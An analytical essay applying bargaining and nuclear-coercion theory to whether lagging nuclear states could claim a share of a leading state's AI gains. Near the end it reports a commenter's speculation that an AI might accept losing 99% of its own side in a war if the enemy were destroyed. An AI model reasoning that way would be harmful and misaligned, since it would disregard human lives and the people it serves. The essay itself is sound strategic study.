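# Whether nuclear weapons would let states that lag in AI claim a share of its gains

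## What a lagging nuclear state could ask for, and why it might get it

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial intelligence that does most or all intellectual work better than people. If one succeeds well before the others, its host country could become far richer and more powerful than any other. Some of the countries left behind would have nuclear weapons, and one of them might demand part of the leader's gains and back the demand with the danger of nuclear war.

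Few writers have asked directly whether such a demand would work, or whether a settlement would last. Writers on AI and nuclear weapons mostly discuss whether a lagging country would attack the leader, or whether the leader could disarm it. The theory of bargaining under threat of war is much older than the AI boom, and applying it here takes some guesswork.

The *leader* here means the state that is ahead in AI and receives most of the gains. A *lagging state* is behind in AI and, unless otherwise noted, has nuclear weapons. *AI gains* are the extra output, technology and power that advanced AI brings to those who have it.

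### How one country could outgrow the rest

Countries already differ enormously in wealth, so the question matters most if AI would make the gaps wider than any seen before. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that it could, though he calls his argument speculative and tentative.

If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same steady percentage rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson thinks such ratios would no longer stay fixed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), once machines can do physical as well as mental work. A country could then spend its output on chips and robots, whose labour would produce more output to spend on more chips and robots. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, which he calls superexponential growth.

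Davidson's charts use the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. An economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and any gap at the start keeps widening. In his example, two countries follow the same path and one has 50% more output than the other. At growth of 3% a year, the larger country is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as both accelerate, but more and more growth happens in those 14 years. When output doubles every two years, 14 years means seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller and accounts for over 99% of their combined output. In the simple version of the argument, the leader eventually produces more than 99% of the whole world's output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists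 do not expect AGI to speed growth up by much.

The simple version leaves out trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore has to produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest without trading with them. Davidson finds it plausible that an AI leader would pass that threshold. He notes that Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and that an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 70%. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at 8%. Also, no country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. In Davidson's illustration, cutting off trade might temporarily reduce a country's output to a third, but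 a country whose economy doubled every year or faster would soon recover.

Davidson finds it hardest to answer the objection that technology spreads. A country behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and many of the new machines would end up there. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine a small group that had seized power doing this, or the United States and its allies doing it by extending their current export controls on AI chips. He doubts that a government would do it in ordinary circumstances, and he is unsure whether the leader would ever pass 90% of world output.

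Engineers without comparable AI would have to reverse-engineer the leader's products at human speed while the leader's systems designed the next ones, so a machine might be obsolete by the time they understood it. A country with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy almost as fast as the leader invented. A lagging state therefore has a strong reason to want access to the models themselves, as well as to the goods they help make.

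Davidson presents outgrowing the world as a peaceful route to a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all other states. Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

### What nuclear weapons change

Economic size alone does not let one country dominate a nuclear-armed one. The United States already produces roughly fifteen times as much as Russia but cannot dictate to it, because Russia has a *survivable deterrent*, also called a secure second strike. This means that enough of its nuclear force would survive any first strike to inflict unacceptable damage in reply. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers work well for this because an attacker has trouble finding them all at once. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), even an attacker that would win the war holds back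 because of the destruction that retaliation would cause. Whether this protection could outlast a large lead in AI is disputed, and Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is among those who think it might not.

Protection of this kind is *deterrence*, a threat meant to stop someone from doing something. To get a share of AI gains, a lagging state would need *compellence*, a threat meant to make someone do something. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A state that deters announces what it will do if the other side crosses a line and then waits, whereas a state that compels has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. Russia's promise to retaliate against a nuclear attack is deterrence, while threatening war unless an American company handed over its best model would be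 compellence. Scholars generally find that compellence succeeds less often than deterrence, so evidence that nuclear weapons keep their owners safe is poor evidence that they can bring in money or technology.

Still, nuclear arms may matter in a contest short of war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that nuclear deterrence does not end coercion or intense competition between states but changes what determines who prevails. In the tradition of Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis, which Winter-Levy invokes, the outcome depends in good part on *resolve*, the highest risk of war that a side will run rather than give way. An economy a hundred times larger does not by itself give a state resolve, and a poor state defending something vital may have more of it than a rich one.

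### What the lagging state could demand

A lagging nuclear state might want access to the leader's models and to the computing power that runs them. In a 2026 piece for Forethought's newsletter, Davidson describes one such arrangement, in which American allies keep supplying the United States with advanced chips and keep getting its best AI in return.

A more ambitious government would ask for the technology itself, meaning the designs, equipment and know-how to produce without the leader's help. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a loose precedent. According to *IAEA Solution* (2022), part of the treaty was a bargain in which the nuclear powers would share civilian nuclear technology and other countries would commit not to pursue nuclear weapons.

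Finally, a lagging state could ask for a share of the wealth, as regular payments, stakes in companies or a fixed fraction of future income. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers major powers making such deals before anyone knows who will come out ahead, so that each in effect insures itself against losing. In its scenario without early deals, one power pulls ahead, and by then it is too late to negotiate and the losers get nothing.

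None of these examples involves a nuclear threat. Exchanging chips for models is a trade, the treaty gave states benefits in return for restraint, and insurance appeals to governments that do not yet know whether they will win. The examples give an idea of what states could transfer to one another, but not of what a state could get by making threats.

The demands also differ in how much power they would give the lagging state. *Benefit-sharing* gives others income or services from AI, while *power-sharing* gives them capabilities or control that make them stronger. A yearly payment is fairly pure benefit-sharing, and a transfer of chip-making technology is power-sharing. Access to models could be either. If the leader can switch the service off, the recipient benefits but depends on the leader. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*,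 describe a stronger form of access, in which security hardware built into AI chips would let a country run a shared model privately on its own machines. The leader could not take the model back, and the recipient could not extract it or remove its safeguards. This is much closer to power-sharing, and a leader would presumably resist it more than a yearly payment.

### Nuclear leverage and the more modest aim

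Davidson's 2026 newsletter piece makes one of the few direct recommendations on the subject. He addresses "middle powers", by which he mainly means liberal democracies with some influence over AI (Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan). He expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to appear under American jurisdiction and leave these countries far behind. He recommends that they keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is advancing quickly, mostly by making themselves useful to the United States and keeping open the option of siding with China. He lists keeping a nuclear second-strike capability as one measure, after factories, robots and solar panels. He writes that "the point isn't to use it" but to improve their leverage later on. Among these countries, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons.

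He wants that leverage mainly for protection from domination. He proposes that the middle powers press for superintelligence that refuses to help the United States or China crush them, though he questions whether this is feasible. Even if they succeeded, the United States could still outgrow them. Their citizens might be very rich in absolute terms and live free of interference, while their countries had much less influence in the world. This aim is more modest than a share of the gains, and the leader would give up less to grant it. In his optimistic case, the United States gives up the option of seizing control of other nations, which was not an important goal for it. In exchange, the other nations cooperate economically, leave American data centres alone and do not threaten nuclear war. He also suggests a bolder version, in which superintelligence would guarantee other countries equal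 access to the best AI, but he gives it only two sentences.

Aarne and Petrie draw a similar line between two kinds of assurance. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader race ahead but commits it not to threaten others, and in particular not to undermine their nuclear deterrents. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead, for instance by requiring it to share its leading models. They argue that leading states would vastly prefer to offer sovereignty, because the alternative means giving up a very large technological advantage. Lagging states have reason to push for the balance of power early, since a promise not to build foreseeable weapons would do little to protect them from weapons nobody has yet imagined. In a footnote that comes closer than most of the literature to the demand at issue here, Aarne and Petrie consider a state that has waited too long but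 still has its nuclear arms. They say it could in principle use them to press for a balance-of-power guarantee, though from a weaker position, and they are doubtful about the outcome.

A lagging state seems more likely to run nuclear risks to survive than to get a share of another country's AI income. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word "trampling" for the fear that a leader would use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's existence, and argues that rivals might accept the danger of nuclear escalation to prevent this. But the two aims can be hard to separate. If falling behind in AI means losing the ability to defend itself, a government could describe a demand for technology as self-defence, perhaps correctly.

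### The argument in four premises

Put together, these pieces make an argument that a lagging nuclear state could get a share and keep it:

1. Paying a share costs the leader less than the risk of nuclear war.
2. The leader believes the threat.
3. The lagging state's deterrent stays survivable as the leader's advantage grows.
4. Some arrangement holds both sides to the deal.

The sections below test the premises in this order. The first two premises and the last rest largely on general theories of bargaining and coercion. Writers on AI have argued most about the third.

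Nuclear war could destroy much of what the leader had gained, so the leader might prefer to give up a small share of a vastly larger economy. Bargaining theorists call what each side gets if they make no deal the *disagreement point*. If that outcome is war, and war would harm both sides, there will normally be a *bargaining range*, a set of divisions that both prefer to fighting. But a refusal may not lead to war. If the lagging state does nothing, the leader keeps everything, so it has no reason to share.

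So the first premise depends on the second, and the second has an obvious weakness, because a government that started a nuclear war over money would be inviting its own destruction. A lagging state could make a less drastic threat through *brinkmanship*, which is coercion by raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls, for example by putting forces on alert during a confrontation. The state leading in AI would then have to decide whether keeping the share is worth a given chance of catastrophe, and guess how far the other side would go.

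A deterrent that works on the day of the demand might be enough for a single payment. Lasting payments also need the last two premises, because the AI that makes the leader rich may also help it find submarines or shoot down missiles. The leader could sign a deal in good faith and later no longer fear the lagging state's weapons. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. The problem can also arise if the lagging state demands more after being paid. A lagging state that expected the leader to break the deal would want its share early, or in a form the leader could not take back, but the leader would be least willing to grant those terms.

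## How large a share the threat of war could justify

The first premise compares a share of the AI gains with the damage from a war. The AI figures below illustrate general theories of bargaining and are not estimates.

### Why there is usually a deal better than war

The political scientist James Fearon began *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) by asking why states ever fight. War is costly for both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or wealth it would end in.

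To see what deals are available, count all the AI gains as 1 and suppose that the winner of a war would take everything. If the lagging state would win with probability p, it can expect p from a war, minus what the war costs it, c(lagging). It prefers any share larger than p − c(lagging) to fighting. The leader can expect 1 − p − c(leader) from a war. If it pays a share x, it keeps 1 − x, which beats war as long as x is smaller than p + c(leader). So both sides prefer peace at any share between

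p − c(lagging) and p + c(leader).

The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to war, and its width is the sum of their costs of war. Suppose the total gains are worth 1, the lagging state would win with probability 0.2, and war would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.1 to the lagging state and 0.7 to the leader, so both would prefer any deal that gives the lagging state between 0.1 and 0.3. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both are better off with any split that gives each of them at least $31.

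The result requires that neither government enjoys gambling on war, which Fearon thinks is true of nearly all leaders. It also requires that the prize can be divided, and he argues that almost any prize can be, because states can pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Income from AI is as easy to divide as any other money. Sole possession of the strongest models is harder to divide, though the leading state could pay compensation for keeping it. A payment in technology would change who is likely to win a later war, which makes the deal harder to keep.

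Two sides may not recognize that a range of acceptable deals exists. If both people in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would hold out for at least $80, and they would never agree.

### When war costs more than the prize

Each side would lose far more than a tenth of the prize in a nuclear war. Suppose each would lose one and a half times the total AI gains. With p still at 0.2, the formula gives a range from −1.3 to 1.7. Nobody can receive less than none of the gains or more than all of them, so Fearon's proof cuts the range off at 0 and 1. Both sides would then prefer any division to war, including one in which the leader hands over everything or the lagging state gets nothing. Overconfidence can no longer prevent a deal, because even a government certain of victory would lose 1.5 to win a prize of 1.

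The first premise looks very strong here, because a leader that had to choose between certain nuclear war and giving up a large share would give up the share. But the range runs from nothing to everything, so it no longer helps predict the share.

Fearon measures the damage from war relative to the stakes, so the same damage counts for less when the prize is larger. Damage of 2,000 is twice a prize of 1,000 but only a tenth of a prize of 20,000, which would bring the range back to 0.1 to 0.3. If AI makes the prize large enough, the leader might therefore become more willing to fight over it. I doubt this reasoning holds for nuclear war, which would destroy many of the data centres, factories and cities that produce the gains, so the damage would grow with the prize. Governments also don't seem to trade cities for income at any ordinary rate. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the risk of losing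 one major city is enough to keep the United States out of an all-out war with China.

A leader might also try to avoid both paying and being hit by destroying the other side's arsenal first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build AGI, has a formula for the smallest prize that would justify this:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

π is the chance that the strike destroys the arsenal before the other side can retaliate, D is the damage if it fails, and I is a cost that the attacker bears in either case. If I is zero, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least D. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must be at least nine times D. As π approaches zero, the required prize grows without limit. So a first strike is a poor alternative to giving up a share of the gains as long as the lagging state's deterrent is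 survivable.

The range now includes zero, which is what the lagging state already gets, so threatening war may gain it nothing. Fearon's appendix describes a game in which one state proposes a division and the other either accepts it or goes to war. Suppose the leader proposes to keep everything. In the example where war costs 0.1, the lagging state can expect 0.1 from fighting, so it would fight, and the leader has to offer at least that much. If war costs 1.5, the lagging state does better to accept nothing. The leader's fear of war does not help the lagging state here, because the lagging state would have to start the war.

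### Nash's solution and the disagreement point

Economists need a theory of bargaining to get from a range of possible divisions to a single one. The best-known theory comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two fully rational people with equal bargaining skill. His solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, where each side's gain is how much better off it is with the deal than without it.

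Suppose the two sides have a total of T to divide, and that without a deal they would get d(lagging) and d(leader). If the lagging state receives x, the product is

(x − d(lagging)) × (T − x − d(leader)).

The two factors always add up to T − d(lagging) − d(leader), so their product is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. This rule holds when both sides value money in proportion to its amount. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derived his solution both from general properties that a reasonable solution should have and from a model of the negotiation itself.

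Suppose the leader's AI gains are 1,000 and the lagging state could add 100 by cooperating, perhaps by supplying components or opening its market. If the two fail to agree, they might stay at peace without cooperating, leaving the leader with 1,000 and the lagging state with nothing. A deal adds 100, and splitting that evenly gives the lagging state 50 and the leader 1,050.

Suppose instead that failure to agree means war, and that war would ruin both sides equally. The leader would then lose its 1,000 without a deal, so the whole 1,000 is open to bargaining, and an equal split gives the lagging state 500. That share stays the same however severe the ruin is, as long as it is equally bad for both.

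The lagging state has the same weapons and is equally useful to the leader in both cases, yet it gets ten times as much in one as in the other because the disagreement point is different. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gives an intuition for equal splits in a related model of his own. Whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough. A leader that tried to keep 900 of the 1,000 would have far more at stake than its opponent in the case of ruin, but almost nothing at stake in the case of peace.

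The figure of 500 depends on the assumption that war would ruin both states equally. If war would leave the leader at −500 and the lagging state at −900, Nash's solution gives the lagging state 300. A small country that would cease to exist, facing a large one that would lose some of its cities, is probably in this position. There is no agreed way to put a number on the end of a country, so these figures show only that the state with more to lose from war gets a smaller share, not how much smaller.

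A lagging state that badly needed money would also get less. Suppose failing to agree would leave both sides with zero, and the lagging state valued money at its square root, so that four times the money was worth only twice as much to it. Under Nash's solution, it would then get 333.

In another theory of bargaining, the split depends mainly on how impatient each side is. Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two people take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and both dislike delay. When the time between offers is short and both are equally patient, they split the money about equally. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein 1989) surveys this game and its variants. If the lagging state valued a payment 10% less for each year of waiting and the leader only 5% less, the lagging state would get about 33 of the 100 that cooperation adds. A government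 that sees itself falling further behind every year may well be the more impatient side.

The same survey says the disagreement point should be what each side gets while the talks drag on without a result. In a strike over wages, for example, it is the income of the union and the firm during the strike. The strike gives the union power because the firm loses money every day that it lasts. The leader in AI would lose only what the lagging state's cooperation adds, because its models and data centres would keep earning during the talks. By this rule the lagging state gets something close to 50.

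### Nuclear war as an outside option

One might object that the lagging state could go to war rather than sit through long talks. Economists use the term *outside option* for an alternative that a bargainer can leave the talks to take, such as another job offer during a salary negotiation.

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued that an alternative worse than the deal already available does not change the deal, which is known as the *outside option principle*. Suppose two equally patient people are dividing 100 and would normally settle on 50 each. If one of them has an outside option worth 30, the split should stay at 50, because the other side knows that nobody would give up 50 for 30. If the outside option were worth 60, the threat to leave would be real, and the other side would have to offer 60, but no more. The usual method instead treats the outside option as the disagreement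 point in Nash's solution, which would give the person with the option worth 30 that amount plus half of the remaining 70, or 65. In *An outside option experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton found that their principle predicted outcomes well compared with the usual method.

The political scientist Robert Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, worked out what this means for war. In his model, two states take turns proposing a division, and either can instead try to impose one by force, at a cost. He calls a state dissatisfied if it expects to get more by force than it would get by bargaining if force were impossible. Because force is costly, at most one state can be dissatisfied. If one is, the other in effect makes a single final offer, and the dissatisfied state either accepts it or fights. If neither is dissatisfied, the possibility of war does not change the result.

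In the example with the limited war, the lagging state could expect to get 0.1 of the gains by fighting, or 100 out of 1,000. That is more than the 50 it would get for its cooperation, so it is dissatisfied in Powell's sense, and the leader would have to offer it about 100. If its losses from war were instead one and a half times the gains, war would be worth −1,300 to it, so it would be satisfied and get 50. The threat of a limited war would therefore get the lagging state more than the threat of a ruinous one, because it might actually choose to fight the limited war.

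Nuclear war over a share of AI income therefore looks like an alternative that, under the principle, bargainers should ignore. A leader that reasoned this way could treat the threat as what Binmore and colleagues call "mere bombast".

A lagging state might fear that the leader would conquer or destroy it, not just leave it poor. War might then be the better option, and the state's threat to fight would be credible. But the leader would only need to offer something better than war, and a believable promise to leave the lagging state alone would be enough. On this reasoning, a nuclear threat can protect a country's independence without winning it a share of AI's gains. That fits the view of Davidson and of Aarne and Petrie that leaders will find it much easier to offer security than a share.

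The principle also depends on how people bargain. In the standard model, a bargainer can leave only after hearing and refusing the other side's offer. Shaked studied bargainers who can leave right after the other side refuses their own offer, as in quick deals over the telephone. They can threaten that an offer is final, and the theory allows outcomes in which the other side believes the threat as well as outcomes in which it does not. The survey also notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, using a different model, reached very different conclusions about outside options. A nuclear crisis has no settled rules about who speaks last, so I would not put much weight on the principle's exact prediction. I would put more weight on the reason behind it, which is that a government has trouble using a threat it would regret carrying out.

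### Threats that bind the side making them

The best reply is that a government might arrange things so that it could not back down. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his bargaining theory to binding threats. Each side first announces, irrevocably, what it will do if they fail to agree. They then bargain, and the disagreement point is the result of carrying out both threats. Economists call this the variable-threat model because the sides' choice of threats sets the disagreement point. A threat in this model can work even if nobody would want to carry it out when the time came.

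When both sides value money in proportion to its amount, a threat raises the threatening side's share by half the difference between the opponent's loss and its own if the threat were carried out. Suppose the lagging state commits itself to an action that would cost it 100 and the leader 300. Its share rises by 100, from 50 to 150. The extreme case is a war that would leave both sides equally badly off. The leader starts with 1,000 of the gains and the lagging state with none, so the leader would lose 1,000 more, and the threat raises the lagging state's share by 500. This is the 500 in the earlier example, and adding the lagging state's 50 for cooperation brings the total to 550.

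The leader can make threats too. If it commits itself to a trade embargo that would cost the lagging state 200 and the leader 50, the lagging state's share falls from 150 to 75. A rich leader can make many such threats, and most are much more credible than a threat of nuclear war.

The leading state could also bind itself never to pay. Thomas Schelling described bargaining as a struggle to become committed to a favourable position before the other side does, and if both sides succeed, they are stuck. Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers who can back down from such a position but do not know in advance how much they will lose by doing so. He found that they may fail to reach agreement, and that making it harder to back down does not necessarily make failure less likely. A lagging state that made its threat harder to withdraw might therefore end up in a war that neither side wanted.

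Later economists have questioned Nash's assumption that threats bind. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, points out that committing to a threat is voluntary in principle, and extends Nash's model to include that choice. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, rebuilt the model as a series of offers, with and without commitment, and recovered Nash's results only by adding assumptions. But Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. Nuclear powers do deal with each other repeatedly, but no court would enforce a contract between them.

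Schelling gave many examples of how hard it is to make a real commitment to a take-it-or-leave-it position. Binmore and his co-authors share his doubts but add that where such threats are realistic, they "will clearly be overwhelmingly important".

### What a partly believed threat is worth

The threat of war can affect the deal even if the leader is not certain that war would follow. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, distinguish two reasons why bargainers settle, impatience and fear that the talks will break down. Such a breakdown is an accident or an outside event, so nobody has to choose it. Brinkmanship creates a similar risk. The outside option principle does not rule it out, because the lagging state never has to deliberately start a war.

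Suppose both sides believe that failing to agree would lead, with probability q, to a war that ruins them equally, and otherwise to peace without cooperation. Nash's bargaining solution then gives the lagging state 50 + 500q. The 50 is its half of what cooperation adds, and the 500q comes from the threat of war.

| Chance of war if the two sides fail to agree | Lagging state gets | Leader keeps |
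|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 1,050 |
| 1% | 55 | 1,045 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 300 | 800 |
| 100% | 550 | 550 |

A small risk that lasts for years could justify a larger share than the table might suggest. A formula in the 1989 survey weighs the yearly risk of breakdown against the bargainers' impatience. If governments value a payment 4% less for each year they wait, a 1% risk of war in every year without a deal counts as much as a single 20% chance of war, and the lagging state would get 150. To get it, the lagging state would have to keep running the risk for as long as the leader refused, and the leader would have to believe that it was willing to.

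The lagging state cannot convince the leading state that it would risk war just by saying so. A government that would never risk war over AI income has the same reason to make that claim as a government that means it. Fearon added announcements to his game of offer and war, letting a state describe its costs of war before it received an offer. In the equilibria he analysed, the announcement changed neither the offer nor the risk of war. If the leading state still puts the chance of war at 1% after hearing the lagging state's threats, it would offer 55, only 5 more than it would offer a state with no nuclear weapons.

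## Whether a nuclear threat over AI gains would be believed

How much of the gains a lagging state can get depends on how likely the leader thinks war would be if it refused to share them. Announcing a threat is not enough to convince the leader, which has to judge whether the lagging state would go through with a war that would probably destroy it.

### A war that no government would choose

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, treats the credibility of nuclear threats as the basic problem of nuclear strategy. When both sides can destroy each other, it is also unclear why either could coerce the other.

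In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), RAND Corporation analyst Daniel Ellsberg listed four ways a blackmailer can make a threat plausible: committing irrevocably to carrying it out, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing (or being) irrational.

A government could make a nuclear threat more believable by automating its response, but this would not work well for a demand for AI income. Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that countries afraid of losing their arsenals to AI might deploy "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. A government might accept the risk of an accidental launch to deter an attack that would destroy it anyway. It would be much stranger to build a system that launched when a payment was late, because a technical fault or a slow negotiation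 could then destroy the country.

A forfeit is easier to arrange. The government could make its demand in public, so that backing down would humiliate it. Humiliation is far less bad than nuclear war, though, so a forfeit might persuade the leading state that the government would take some risk of war, but not that it would choose to fight.

A reputation for recklessness might help more. Powell describes a rogue state as one willing to run more risk than an ordinary state, and in his model such a state does better the more resolute the United States believes it to be. He sees little evidence that any government would prefer full retaliation to backing down. A reckless reputation could also hurt a state that wants regular payments, because the AI leader may doubt that such a state would keep its side of a deal.

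### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's way around the problem was brinkmanship. He called the threats it depends on "threats that leave something to chance".

Such threats work because governments do not fully control events in a crisis or a limited war. A local commander might fire without orders, or one side might mistake an exercise for an attack. Each step further into the crisis makes this kind of accident more likely. At each step, either government can back down or hang on a little longer, hoping the other will find the situation too dangerous. Even a government that would rather back down than go to war may hang on if the chance of war is small.

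Powell stresses that governments do this reluctantly. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's findings on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when leading American officials believed that nuclear war could come without either side deciding to start one. They accepted some risk of war and consciously manipulated it to affect what the Soviet Union could do.

Trachtenberg also criticizes the theory. According to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among security scholars, he argued that the idea of accidental war rests to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of a single episode, the crisis of July 1914. If great wars rarely start by accident, a crisis is less dangerous than Schelling's followers suppose. The threats could still work as long as leaders believed in the danger, as officials did in 1962.

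Scholars also disagree about how likely accidents are in newer nuclear states. Powell reports that some expect more risk because control over the weapons is weaker, while others expect less because the arsenals are small. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz saw no reason to expect a difference, but he believed that deterrence comes from the small remaining risk of use. A lagging state that controlled its weapons very safely would therefore have less risk to bargain with.

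The threat also requires a crisis that can get out of hand. Soldiers faced each other in Berlin, and ships faced each other off Cuba, but a dispute over the income of AI companies has no such front line. The game theory paper *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* extends Schelling's idea to conventional fighting over an asset, which may escalate to nuclear war by accident, but an army cannot occupy most of the gains from AI. The lagging state would probably have to create a confrontation elsewhere, perhaps by threatening a neighbour that the leading state protects, and offer to end it in return for a share.

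The AI leader might do better in such a confrontation. Standard accounts of brinkmanship give military strength almost no role, but Powell's later model, in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), adds a trade-off in which using more force puts more pressure on the opponent but also makes escalation more likely. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent with conventional forces if two conditions hold, one of which is that it has a limited military option that would succeed without more escalation than it wants. The leader might have many such options against a state far behind in AI, which would have few against the leader.

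The lagging state also has the harder job in compellence, since it would have to start the crisis and keep it dangerous until the leader agreed to share its gains. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, concludes that in practice threats work best for deterrence and promises for compellence.

### How much risk each side would run

Powell derives a formula for a state's resolve, the highest risk it will run. Let s be the stake, meaning how much better off the state is if it gets its way than if it gives in. Let D be how much worse off it is after a nuclear war than if it gives in. If it runs a risk r of war, it has a chance 1 − r of gaining s and a chance r of losing D. The risk is worth running as long as

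(1 − r) × s − r × D ≥ 0,

which means that r can be at most

s / (s + D).

Powell counts the reward for winning and the cost of submitting separately. Adding them together gives the stake used here.

Suppose that a share of the AI gains is worth 10 to both sides, and that in a war the lagging state would lose 100 and the leader would lose 1,000 because it is richer. The lagging state would then accept a risk of war of up to 10/110, or about 9%, to get the share, while the leader would accept only up to 10/1,010, or about 1%, to keep it, so the leader would give way first.

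Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the two sides bid risk instead of money. The side willing to bid more wins, but both run the risk at which the loser drops out. If the leader dropped out when the risk reached 1%, the lagging state would also run that risk, which is well below its limit. It would have a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 100, an average gain of 8.9.

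If both sides knew these limits, there would be no crisis. The leader would know that it was going to quit at 1%, before its opponent did, so it would do better to give the lagging state its share at once. In Powell's model, crises happen only when it is unclear which side is more resolute. Each then escalates in the hope that the other will quit, and learns as the crisis goes on that its opponent is more resolute than it thought.

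Under this kind of uncertainty, states stop well short of their limits. A state's limit is the risk it would run if doing so were sure to bring victory. In a real crisis, holding on a little longer adds to the danger and makes the other side only a little more likely to quit. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's limit is 10% or less, and a state whose own limit is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. A lagging state with a limit of 9% might therefore give up fairly early if the leader did not.

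The size of the demand makes little difference to who wins. If the share were worth 100 to each side instead of 10, the lagging state's limit would be 50% and the leader's about 9%, so the leader would still give way first. On these assumptions, a poor nuclear state could demand almost anything from a rich one. Nuclear states have not grown rich by making such demands, so at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

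### Why the leader might hold out

The result depends on who has more to gain and who has more to lose. The first row of the table repeats the original example, and each other row changes something about it.

| Assumption | Lagging state's limit | Leader's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stake of 10 for both; war costs 100 and 1,000 | 9% | 1% |
| Paying would lead other states to make demands, so the leader's stake is 100 | 9% | 9% |
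| War would cost each side 1,000, mostly in lives | 1% | 1% |
| War would cost the lagging state 1,000 and the leader 300 | 1% | 3% |
| The leader's industry would survive, so war would cost it only 100 | 9% | 9% |

The second row is about precedent. A leader that paid one nuclear state might expect others to make similar demands, so it would have more at stake than the first payment. The lagging state's stake would stay the same, because it would not gain from payments to others. If the demands came repeatedly from the same state, and the leader expected to pay it 100 over the years, that state would expect to receive 100, and both limits would rise. Fear of endless demands therefore makes the leader much tougher only if it expects other claimants, or if the lagging state does not think far ahead.

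The original figures treat war mostly as a loss of wealth. But the main loss may be lives, and better AI does not give a country more people to lose. If war would kill similar numbers on both sides, the poorer state's advantage shrinks or disappears. Some of it could remain, because an extra 10 matters less to a very rich country than to a poor one, and the leading state might not want to risk its cities for money it would hardly notice.

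A small lagging state could have more to lose from war than the leader. In that case, shown in the fourth row, the leader is willing to run more risk than the lagging state, and the threat fails.

AI could also reduce what the leader has to lose. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, argued that AI infrastructure can be spread out and that copies of an AI lost in a war can be restored from backups. An AI might therefore accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the enemy were completely destroyed, because the remaining 1% could rebuild. The essay's author replied that states which value their civilians are much easier to threaten, and that a democratic United States would not attack China unless it was almost certain to avoid a catastrophic response.

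But the author also worried that, once machines did the work, political leaders would have less reason to protect their people and could find brinkmanship more attractive. His example is an accidental war over an American demand for more of the Moon's surface. If he is right, a highly automated leading state would be harder to blackmail and more inclined to make demands of its own. This would also weaken the previous section's assumption that war damage would grow with the AI gains, because that assumption depended on the data centres and factories being destroyed.

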